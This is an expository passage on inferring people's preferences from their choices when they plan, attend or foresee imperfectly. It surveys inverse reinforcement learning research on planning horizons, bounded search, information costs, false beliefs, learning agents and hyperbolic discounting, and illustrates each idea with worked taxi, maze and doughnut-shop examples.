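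Observing the person in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to an added constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The £15 charge for the bicycle is a change of this kind. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) goes further by letting the learner create different environments for the agent it is studying. Some predictions don't need any of this, because every reward function that fits the choices leads to the same prediction.

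All of these conditions assume the nearly flawless planner of the simple reward model. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work adapts the methods to people who cannot optimise. If the woman's planner might be the minimiser in the table, the charge for the bicycle does not help show what she wants, since a minimiser with reversed rewards would respond to it exactly as a maximiser would.

### Assumptions people already share

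In practice, people separate wants from mistakes all the time, as Russell did with Lee Sedol's losing move. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and point out that their result applies to human observers too. If observers agree, they must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

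Such assumptions easily rule out the minimiser but are less reliable in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and later work showing that people are partly blind to their own biases. Observers may also agree because they share a mistake.

A more systematic approach is to study the planner in tasks where the wants are obvious, then use the estimated planner where the rewards are unknown. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes researchers who used tasks with known rewards to estimate either β or people's beliefs about what their actions would lead to. Another team estimated people's driving skill by assuming that drivers do not want to hit obstacles. This approach replaces a guess about the planner with two smaller assumptions: that the researchers are right about the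 rewards in the first task, and that people plan the same way in the second. The second assumption could easily fail, since a woman might think ten moves ahead at chess but never reconsider how she travels on Tuesdays.

One could also try to derive the planner from theory, by supposing that people's habits of thought make the best use of limited computing power in the environments where they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people want roughly what evolution selects for, which they say is certainly false.

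### Behaviour in more situations

Suppose the friend mentions the bicycle one Tuesday and the woman cycles. If the reminder changed only which options she considered, she wanted to cycle all along and had not thought of it. But the offer could also have given her a new want, such as not seeming ungrateful. Or she could have no wants, only a slightly more complicated habit of cycling when reminded and otherwise taking a taxi. Observing her in more situations narrows down what she wants only if the analyst assumes that either her wants or her way of planning stays the same from one to the next.

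That assumption can be fairly weak. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study several people who pursue the same rewards imperfectly. The analyst assumes a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, without modelling how they err, and keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

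The analyst's conclusions in the taxi example depend on the limit. Suppose the rewards for the taxi and the bicycle add up to 1, and the woman always takes the taxi. With a limit of 0.2, the bicycle can be worth at most 0.6, because if it were worth more, she would be losing more than 0.2. If the bicycle is actually worth 0.8 and the taxi 0.2, she is losing 0.6, and the analyst has ruled out the truth. A limit of 1 would avoid this error but rule out nothing. No limit can rule out that she values both equally, and Kim and colleagues recognise that this problem needs separate treatment.

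### Evidence other than choices

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. She takes the same action in both cases even though she wants opposite things.

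If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that estimate. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what each signal stands for.

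It would be easier to ask Alice, but her answer is also behaviour, and she has a reason not to tell Bob's friends that she lost on purpose. Even a sincere answer can mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. To treat her answer as evidence, we therefore have to assume that she knows what she wants and is willing to say so. That assumption is often reasonable, and it is easier to check than one about her whole way of planning, since we can, for example, ask her again in different words.

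Models of limited planning, changing motives and nested goals all rest on assumptions of this kind. One analyst might say that the woman cannot work out which option is best, another that she wants different things on different days, and a third that she settled on taxis long ago and no longer compares them with other options. All three explanations could fit her Tuesdays equally well, but each would lead a friend to help her differently. Anyone who uses one of these models therefore has to justify it by more than its fit to those trips, because a wrong model of how she plans can produce a confident but false account of what she wants.

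## Modelling limited planning and attention

Suppose a woman is choosing between two paths. Path A gives an immediate reward of 3. Path B gives −1 on the first step, −1 on the second and 10 on the third. Without discounting, B is worth 8 in total, so anyone who considered all three steps would take it. But she looks only two steps ahead, sees a total of −2 for B, and takes A.

An observer who assumes that she planned the whole way will conclude that B is worth less than 3 to her. Since B is worth the prize minus 2, the prize must then be worth less than 5. In fact she values the prize at 10 but didn't plan far enough ahead to consider it. The observer could instead assume that she values the prize at 10 and conclude that she is impatient, since any discount factor below about 0.68 would make A the better path.

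Other choices could show why someone took A. If the prize rises to 1,000, someone with a discount factor of 0.6 switches to B, but the two-step planner still takes A because she doesn't see the prize. If B instead loses one of its costly steps, the two-step planner switches to B, but someone who valued the prize at only 3 would not.

### Planning horizons

A person's *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that she plans. The simplest model of limited planning assumes a fixed horizon, which suits tasks made up of many similar steps, such as following roads. Kim, Jeong and colleagues mention in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) that a ten-step horizon predicted routes in Google Maps at least as well as an unlimited one.

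A fixed horizon is too rigid for many other tasks. In experiments that Kim and colleagues cite, people planned less deeply under time pressure, and a large loss could make them stop thinking about a line of action. People also tend to have some idea of what lies beyond their horizon, even if they haven't worked it out. The two-step planner above assigns no value to anything after the second step, which is probably too extreme.

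Kim and colleagues built a model that allows for both points. It has one reward function and several policies, each with its own horizon. A policy with a horizon of five steps adds up the rewards over five steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. A small neural network, called a *router*, takes the current state as input and assigns each horizon a probability. The model's prediction is the average of the policies, weighted by those probabilities.

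They tested it on two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road on foot, and the model could choose among horizons of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway, and the horizons ran from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched what people did, on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

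| Model | Crossing on foot | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed horizon | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Horizon varies between episodes | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Horizon varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Most of the improvement over the standard model came from using a single short horizon in the pedestrian task and from letting the horizon vary in the highway task. But direct imitation, which learns which action goes with each state without inferring what people want, predicted people's actions better than any of the planning models. Predictive accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that people plan the way the model does. When each model controlled the pedestrian or the car for whole episodes, the foresight model came slightly closer than direct imitation to each participant's success rate.

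The foresight model and the standard model inferred similar rewards, with an average correlation of about 0.75 on foot and 0.86 on the highway. Training the same model twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.88, so switching models changed the rewards little more than repeating the training did. The foresight model's better predictions seem to have come mainly from a better account of planning. An analyst who only wanted these people's rewards would have lost little by using the standard model, but paths A and B show that an analyst can't count on this elsewhere. The agreement also doesn't show that either model is right, since both learned from the same actions by similar methods.

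Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning horizons with questionnaire responses. More anxious people's horizons varied less (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for task score. The correlation could also reflect which horizons people generally used rather than how much they adjusted them to the situation.

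People generally used shorter planning horizons near a vehicle when on foot and longer ones when on the highway. Those who scored higher for acting without thinking, a measure of impulsivity, changed their horizons more in the same direction. After controlling for task score, this relationship was significant on the highway (a correlation of 0.42) but not on foot (−0.25). The highway result needs caution too, because retraining the model gave quite different estimates of how much each person's horizon changed.

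### Search that stops early

The number of steps a person plans ahead is a poor measure of effort when some steps need more thought than others. Planning ten steps down a corridor takes almost no thought, but in chess, one move by each side can lead to hundreds of positions. For puzzles and games, it makes more sense for a model to limit how many possibilities a person examines before acting.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate the limit on a person's search together with the person's goal. They object that the usual models add the same amount of noise to every decision instead of simulating a search that stops at a limit. Their model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting chess moves. The inferred limits also correlated with separate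 measures of chess players' skill. A search limit can also account for Lee Sedol's losing move, which Boltzmann noise explains poorly.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to people who act before they have finished planning. In its model, a person has a goal and a search budget, which is the number of situations she will examine. The budget is random, with moderate values more likely than very small or very large ones. She chooses situations to examine partly at random, favouring those that seem easy to reach and close to the goal. When the budget runs out, she commits to a *partial plan*, the route to the last situation she chose to examine. She follows it until it ends or something unexpected happens, then plans again.

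The observer runs this process in reverse, a method called *sequential inverse plan search*. The observer starts with many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan that someone with that goal might make. After every action, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and less to the others. The observer extends a partial plan only when that plan runs out, and so doesn't have to work out the best route to every goal in advance.

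One of the test tasks was a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. Suppose someone who wants the blue gem uses her first key on the nearest door on the way to it, when she should have collected two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem. A person who planned almost perfectly for the blue gem would hardly ever do this, so an observer using the Boltzmann formula would take it as evidence that she wants something else. But someone with a small search budget could easily make this mistake, and someone who wanted another gem would have little reason to open that door. Her failure is therefore good evidence that she wants the blue gem.

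Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten recordings of agents in the maze, six of which contained a detour or a failure, and asked them at intervals which gem the agent wanted. Inverse plan search correlated with their average answers at 0.89. Bayesian IRL, which uses the Boltzmann formula, reached only 0.51, even though the researchers gave it the paths in advance so that it could finish its calculations. In one recording, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested that it wanted the blue gem. Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow gem more likely, because the Boltzmann formula gives a fairly high probability to undoing earlier steps by mistake.

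Agreement with human observers shows that the method interprets behaviour much as people do, but people could be wrong. A better test is whether it can recover real people's goals when the researchers know them. In a test with five people, its top guess after three-quarters of each path was right 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals. It was right 73% of the time in a task with five possible goals, where people stacked lettered blocks to spell a word.

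The method's accuracy also depends on the planner it assumes. When simulated block-stackers judged their distance from the goal more crudely than the method assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attributed part of such drops to the behaviour, which was so random that any method would have difficulty with it.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. Its agent can take the wrong action by accident, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. For example, it may spell "paer" when it means "pear". People watching this inferred the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack, and so did the extended model. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across 16 recordings in each task, the extended model's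 inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks.

These experiments also show that the extra detail is sometimes unnecessary. The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the extended one on accidental actions in the maze. With the blocks, it also did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent could correct them in one or two moves. A model of limited planning helps most when a mistake lasts a long time or can't be undone.

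These methods all infer a person's goal from a short list and treat each goal as an end in itself rather than part of a larger plan. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) drops the list and represents each possible goal as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and their order.

### A price on information

An analyst often has a long record of a person's similar choices but doesn't know how the person searched among the options. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) model limited planning without describing a search. They assume that a person starts with habitual probabilities of choosing each option, p₀, and that thinking changes these to new probabilities, p. The further p moves from p₀, the more effort the thinking takes.

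The cost formula follows from three assumptions: the cost of making an event certain depends only on how probable it was beforehand, less probable events cost more, and the costs of successive changes add up. Going from a one-in-four chance to certainty must therefore cost twice as much as going from a one-in-two chance, because it halves the possibilities twice. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is −(1/β) × log(probability), where 1/β is the cost per unit of information.

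The person then chooses p to make the following as large as possible:

expected value − (1/β) × the sum of p × log(p ÷ p₀) over all the options

If she has found the best p, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another. This requires value − (1/β) × log(p ÷ p₀) to be the same for every option, and rearranging gives

P(option) = p₀(option) × exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of p₀ × exp(β × value) over all the options

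If all the options are equally habitual, p₀ cancels out and leaves the Boltzmann formula. The constant β, which previously measured only how random her choices were, now also reflects the effort of processing information. It is large when that effort is small, and close to 0 when the effort is so great that she just follows her habit. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, reach the same formula by putting a fixed limit on how far p can move from p₀. They also connect it to *rational inattention*, the theory in economics that people ignore information that isn't worth the effort of processing.

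The habit term lets the formula explain mistakes that always run in the same direction. Suppose the bicycle is worth 1 more than the taxi to the woman in the earlier example, β is 1, and she would take a taxi on 98% of Tuesdays if she didn't think at all. The formula predicts that she takes one on 95%, which matches her record of 19 Tuesdays out of 20. Without the habit term, the same record implied that she valued the taxi at 2.9 more than the bicycle. Always cycling would gain her about 1 unit of value but take about 4 units of thought.

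It is unclear how anyone could follow this formula, because working out the ideal amount of thinking is harder than the original choice, and deciding how long to spend on that would be harder still. Ortega and Braun answer that the person doesn't need to work it out. They compare her to someone who draws numbered balls from an urn, keeps the highest number so far, and stops when her time or patience runs out. The more balls she draws, the more likely she is to end up with the highest number, so the number of draws plays the role of β. Each extra draw helps less than the one before. In one of their examples, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

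In its simplest form, this model does not explain the choice between paths A and B, because the formula starts from the value of each option and the two-step planner never worked out that B was worth 8. Alanqary and colleagues make a similar point about the Boltzmann model they tested, which calculates the value of every situation before acting, so it can only make small slips. A penalty on information suits cases where the person could easily work out what each option is worth but often acts on habit.

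### Costly attention

People also make mistakes because they overlook things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies drivers who plan well but notice only some of what is on the road. It builds on a 2022 theory by Ho and colleagues, in which a person forms a simplified picture of a situation and then plans as if the picture were complete. The value of a picture is how well the person will do by acting on it, minus 1 for each object in it. A driver who is overtaking should notice a car in the passing lane, because she might otherwise hit it. A car parked at the roadside takes effort to notice and doesn't change what she should do.

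Banerjee and colleagues add biases to this theory. For example, someone who has always driven in southern California may overlook ice on the road. In their simulation, a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time, and the reward is 100 for reaching the goal and -100 for hitting a parked car. A driver who sees everything avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first patch, and one with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

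The last driver steers around parked cars on dry roads and never goes out of her way to reach ice. An observer who assumes she pays full attention might wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind hitting parked cars, or that she enjoys ice. Banerjee and colleagues present evidence that standard IRL cannot always reproduce the behaviour of drivers like her.

They then tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 drives each. They recovered biases about traffic cones well, where the penalty for a collision was only 10, and biases about parked cars less well. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that even a driver biased against noticing parked cars usually notices them, so her behaviour shows little of the bias. The researchers also applied the method to traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were again simulated, so nobody yet knows how well the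 method would work on people.

The effort of considering another option can explain why the woman never thinks of the bicycle only if it outweighs what she would gain. In the first version of her story, the bicycle was worth 4.4 and the taxi 3, so she would gain 1.4. If the effort lowers her utility by only 1, she would do better to consider the bicycle. In that case, the analyst also has to assume a bias and needs separate evidence for it.

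### Rational inattention in mice

*Resource-rational analysis* assumes that people and animals make the best use of limited time, attention and computation, so it predicts what they will overlook and how this should change when the rewards change. *Rational inattention in mice* (Grujic, Brus and colleagues, 2022) tested such predictions on seven mice. Each mouse saw two striped patterns and turned a wheel to choose the one closer to vertical. A correct choice earned some milkshake.

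The researchers changed only how much milkshake a mouse earned for each correct choice. The amount was the same for every pattern in one condition, larger for more vertical patterns in another, and larger for more horizontal ones in a third. The rule for a correct choice and the frequency of each pattern stayed the same. If seeing precisely takes effort, a mouse should see more precisely where precision earns it the most milkshake.

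The mice behaved this way, distinguishing near-vertical patterns more precisely when those earned more, and near-horizontal ones more precisely when those did. In all three conditions they also gave more precision to near-vertical patterns, even though near-horizontal ones appeared more often. The model predicts this bias, which may look like a mistake, for animals whose perception is as noisy as theirs. According to the model, the mice could have earned 10 to 20% less milkshake if they had divided their precision badly.

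The model fitted better than the best purely descriptive model with the same number of parameters. Grujic and colleagues also fitted a version that let the mice divide their precision in any way, without assuming that they did it well. This version showed the same shifts and fitted no better overall. The study is small, and the researchers assumed how the cost rises with precision instead of measuring it. But they had little doubt about what the mice wanted, which made it much easier to test how the mice used their attention.

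### Is everything optimal under some cost?

Critics can object that an analyst who is free to choose how much effort thinking takes can make any behaviour look optimal. Whatever the woman does, the analyst can say that doing anything else would have taken too much thought. This objection partly applies to Ortega and Braun's model, where an analyst can still offset a change in β by rescaling the values, as in the plain Boltzmann formula.

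If the analyst can also choose the habit, even the order of her preferences is open. All three accounts in this table predict that she takes a taxi on 95% of Tuesdays when β is 1:

| What she prefers | Taxis with no time to think (β = 0) | Taxis as usual (β = 1) | Taxis with plenty of time (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, by 1 unit | 98% | 95% | 72% |
| Neither | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Taxi, by 1 unit | 87% | 95% | 99% |

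Changing how long she has to think would help to choose between them. If she takes more taxis when she has to decide at once than when she has all morning, then thinking moves her towards the bicycle, and the first row fits best. Paying her to cycle would not help, because all three predict the same response as long as β stays at 1.

Defenders of resource-rational models can therefore reply that a cost explains something only if the analyst measures it separately or uses it to predict new behaviour. The mouse study used a cost to predict how attention would shift when the rewards changed. Jacob and colleagues compared the search limits they inferred with players' skill. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether a person's inferred planning horizon shortens under time pressure, but they have not yet done so.

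Such a test, like any comparison between situations, works only if she wants the same things in both. If she is late for an appointment, she may take a taxi because she now has a good reason to want one, so the analyst should limit her time to decide without making her late.

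## Modelling false beliefs, learning and temptation

Someone can consider every option, plan far enough ahead and still choose badly because she is wrong about the facts. Suppose the woman does think of the bicycle this time. Cycling is worth 4.4 to her and the taxi 3, as before. She believes there is only an even chance that her friend is at home to lend her the bicycle, although the friend is always at home on Tuesdays. If the friend is out, she will miss her appointment, an outcome worth 0. She values trying for the bicycle at 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2, which is less than 3, so she phones for a taxi.

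An analyst who assumes that she knows this will conclude that cycling is worth less than 3 to her. An analyst who knows what she believes can draw only the weaker but correct conclusion that half its value is less than 3, so cycling is worth less than 6. The problem is harder for an analyst who knows neither her beliefs nor her wants, since a low value for cycling and a low chance of getting the bicycle would each explain the taxi. It helps to watch what she does after she gets new information. If she sees the friend at the window and still phones for a taxi, doubt about getting the bicycle no longer explains her choice.

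### Watching someone learn

People who repeatedly make the same kind of choice often find out that they were wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an analyst who watches this happen. In one of their examples, a user of a film service tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. She knows how much she enjoyed each film, but the service only has a record of what she picked.

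Her regret is the total value she loses by not always choosing the best option. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her, comedies 0.5 and westerns 0. If she watches 86 thrillers, 10 comedies and 4 westerns in 100 evenings, her regret is 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 9, or 0.09 per evening. A *no-regret learner* is someone whose average regret per choice falls towards zero as they make more choices.

The service can simply assume that such a person likes best whatever she picked last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the service's total loss from acting on this guess is at most 1 more than her own, because the service only repeats her choices one evening late.

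The service may not be able to learn how much she likes the other genres. She will end up watching thrillers almost every evening whether her rewards are (1, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0.9, 0). The service's safest guess for comedies is 0.7, which is wrong by 0.2 in both cases, however long it observes her. The difference matters if thrillers start to carry an extra charge that lowers their reward by 0.3. She should then switch to comedies if they are worth 0.9, but not if they are worth 0.5.

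We can't count on learning more from her early mistakes, because a no-regret learner need not make any. The proof uses someone who always picks the first option. She has no regret whether she enjoys only that option or enjoys all the options equally, so her choices don't reveal which is true.

Early choices do help an analyst who knows how the person learns. Suppose the person starts by watching each genre a third of the time, then gradually shifts her choices in whatever direction raises her average enjoyment fastest. If comedies are worth 0.5, they are exactly average, so at first she keeps watching them a third of the time. If they are worth 0.9, she watches more of them at first and drops them only later, as thrillers take over. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) studies how to find the rewards that explain each change in the learner's policy. The assumptions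 are demanding, though. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the analyst has to know the learning rate, since a large change could come from strong preferences or from fast learning.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. With β at 1 and rewards of (1, 0.5, 0), she ends up choosing the three genres 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. With (1, 0.9, 0), the shares are 44%, 40% and 16%. The service can now recover the differences between the rewards by taking logarithms of the shares, if it knows β. The researchers prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if her estimates improve fast enough and she keeps trying every option. Their guarantee is weaker when she rarely picks some option, because small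 shares are hard to estimate.

This learner reveals more because she keeps making mistakes, watching a western about one evening in five for the rest of her life. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that she is not a realistic bounded agent either, since she must eventually know exactly what every option is worth.

Their guarantee for this learner covers the inferred rewards. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some method could also keep the total error in predicted choice probabilities from growing faster than the square root of the number of choices. If so, the same method would reliably find her best option. They have not tested these results on people, and leave open what happens when the same option is more enjoyable on some days than others.

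### When a nearer reward reverses the choice

Learning may not help someone who knows all the facts but gives in to whatever is close. The standard model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which

value = reward ÷ (1 + delay)

Suppose a doughnut shop worth 10 to her is three steps down the street, and a café worth 18 is one step beyond it. The table shows how she values each as she walks.

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
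|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |

She prefers the café until she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, and then she prefers the doughnut. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. It cannot happen with the discount factor γ used so far, because γ makes the café worth 1.8 × γ times as much as the doughnut however far she is from them. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that this kind of discounting, called exponential, is the only one that never produces reversals.

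Her plan depends on whether she foresees this. A *naive* person sets off for the café, expecting to get there, but stops for a doughnut. A *sophisticated* person knows she would stop. If another street leads to the café without passing the shop, she will take it even if it is six steps long, because the café is then worth 18 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.57, more than the 2.5 she expects from the doughnut. She won't take a seven-step detour, which would reduce the café's value to 2.25. If there is no other street, she walks to the doughnut shop as the naive person does, but she knows she is going there for a doughnut.

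*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a *resolute* person, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefits have a reward of 30 one step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems better than going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better. The naive person joins and never exercises, the sophisticated person doesn't join, and the resolute person joins and exercises. All three have the same reward function, but an analyst using a simple reward model might conclude that the naive person enjoys paying for gyms and the sophisticated person hates exercise.

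### Inferring wants, beliefs and temptation together

An analyst rarely knows in advance whether someone was misinformed, tempted or neither. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) addressed this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by inferring a person's wants, beliefs and biases together. They used a *gridworld*, a simple map on which an agent moves from square to square, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each place gave one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut could be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

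Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the second doughnut branch, and goes in for a doughnut. Her route is poor whatever she wants, because the first branch was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second branch.

In their model, an agent has a value for each place, beliefs about which places are open, a discount strength and a level of Boltzmann noise. She may also be naive, sophisticated or free of temptation. When predicting her later choices, such as what she will do at the doughnut shop, a naive agent measures delays from the present, while a sophisticated agent measures them from the time she will be choosing. The researchers treated every combination of these settings within a fixed range as equally likely at first, then updated by Bayes' rule.

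This left two main explanations for Alice's behaviour, that she chooses very erratically or that she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, but not too much more. In the street above, for example, if the doughnut is worth 10 and the café x, then setting off for the café requires x/5 > 10/4, so x is more than 12.5. Stopping at the doughnut shop requires x/2 < 10, so x is less than 20. A simple reward model that ignored the first part of her walk would put x below 10.

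Beth's route is harder to interpret if the noodle shop was closed and she may not have known. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have been walking to the noodle shop and settled for the café when she found the noodle shop shut. What the analyst can infer about her preferences depends on what she believed. If she thought the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the analyst can't tell from her route how much she likes them.

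Evans and colleagues then gave the model three walks by one agent. She ate doughnuts on two of them and reached the café by Beth's route on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had gone to the café by mistake.

They compared these inferences with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. The highest-rated explanations were that she gave in to temptation or avoided it. But the participants had seen two earlier walks suggesting that she liked the café best, and they knew that her beliefs were accurate.

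The second experiment removed this help. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations of Alice's route and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. Some suggested that Alice did not know the nearer doughnut branch was open, some that she liked the second branch better, and some that she gave in to temptation. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route, and ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Evans and colleagues explain that temptation fits the routes only if the values fall in a narrow range, like the one from 12.5 to 20 above. Observing more walks could help to choose between the explanations, because ignorance could not explain Alice's choice if she went to the second branch again after seeing that the nearer one was open.

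In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59% but also to an even split, so it is weak evidence that people usually reason as the model does. The result does suggest that many people don't just count choices, since the agent had chosen doughnuts more often. Alice and Beth were invented, so there was no right answer to check against, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

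### Other explanations of impatience

Even a long record of real behaviour may not show that someone was tempted. Many people file their tax returns just before the deadline. They may be procrastinating, but a patient person may also wait, hoping for an easier day, if filing is more trouble on some days than on others.

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask whether an analyst could tell the difference. They use a common variant of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of everything after today by a present-bias factor b, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. If b is 1, she has no present bias. The analyst knows the exact probability that she finishes the task on each day and that the costs and benefits follow the same distribution every day. They prove that if this probability never falls as the deadline approaches,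 the analyst can explain it with any value of b by assuming a suitable distribution of costs and benefits, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

Analysts usually avoid this by assuming a standard shape for the distribution. In one of the paper's examples, the person has no present bias, and the analyst knows the mean and variance but assumes the wrong shape. Depending on the shape assumed, the estimate of b falls anywhere between 0.56 and 0.82, and some of these wrong models fit almost perfectly. It helps to ask the person each day how much she would pay to have someone else do the task. In the same example, five days of answers were of little use, but 20 days were enough to estimate b closely if the analyst already knew that the person did not otherwise discount the future.

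Apparent impatience can also be a problem of foresight. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a person who cares equally about now and later but can imagine the future only roughly. When an estimate is unreliable, it makes sense to move it towards what is typical. If the typical value is 0 and the variance of her errors grows in proportion to the delay, then on average she estimates a reward at

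true reward ÷ (1 + α × delay)

where α is the variance of her errors at a delay of one step, divided by the variance of the true rewards. With α at 1, this gives the same numbers as the table. At the door of the doughnut shop, she takes the doughnut because the café looks like a 9, although she would choose the café if she could foresee the meal clearly.

The poor forecaster would not pay to restrict her later choices, because she expects to know more by then. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter might, but a naive one would see no need to, so a lack of interest in commitment does not distinguish poor forecasting from naive hyperbolic discounting. Better information or more time to think should make the poor forecaster more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2015 study in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a task with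 similar timing that resembled foraging.

People make a related mistake with money. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked 500 people to value delayed payments and also immediate payments described in a complicated way. One such immediate payment was $50 shrunk 12 times by 4% each time, which comes to about $31. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which produced nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as real delays. Fitting the present-bias model to these answers gave a b of 0.85, which could only reflect errors in valuing the payments, because nobody had to wait. People who made larger errors in this task also tended to look more hyperbolic when the delays were real (a correlation of 0.34).

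This shows that the shape of a discount curve for money is poor evidence of temptation, though temptation may still be important, especially for doughnuts. Enke and colleagues recommend testing whether a person's choice changes when both payments are delayed by the same amount of time. Their results suggest that these errors do not distort this test.

Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically may still not be enough to infer her preferences. Suppose an activity affects her now and again one step later, and the analyst knows neither effect. The activity could be a run, worth −4 now and 10 later, or a drink, worth 3 now and −4 later. Both have a hyperbolic value of 1, so she would choose either equally often over doing nothing. But an analyst planning for her with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the run at 5 and the drink at −0.6, and so would encourage the run and discourage the drink.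 Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment, even with unlimited data, when the analyst plans with a discount function that weights the next step differently from hers. As with reward shaping, changing the environment can help tell the two apart. If she has to decide one step in advance, the run is worth 1.33 to her and the drink only 0.17.

### Is temptation a mistake or a motive?

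So far, the hyperbolic model has treated the full 18 and 10 as what she wants and the discounting as an error in how she pursues it. This is also how Evans and colleagues interpret a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias" because "bias" implies the behaviour is a mistake. A person is present-focused if, for example, she picks ice cream over kale for today but kale for tomorrow. Ericson and Laibson point out that she can do this even if her preferences never change.

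Suppose the woman doesn't discount, but walking past an open doughnut shop takes willpower, which reduces her reward by 9. Passing the shop to reach the café is then worth 18 − 9 = 9, so stopping for a doughnut is better. Reaching the café by a street with no doughnut shop would be worth the full 18, less the effort of any extra walking. On this account, Beth's detour is the best route for someone with her reward function. Alice's only mistake is falsely believing that she would find the shop easier to pass.

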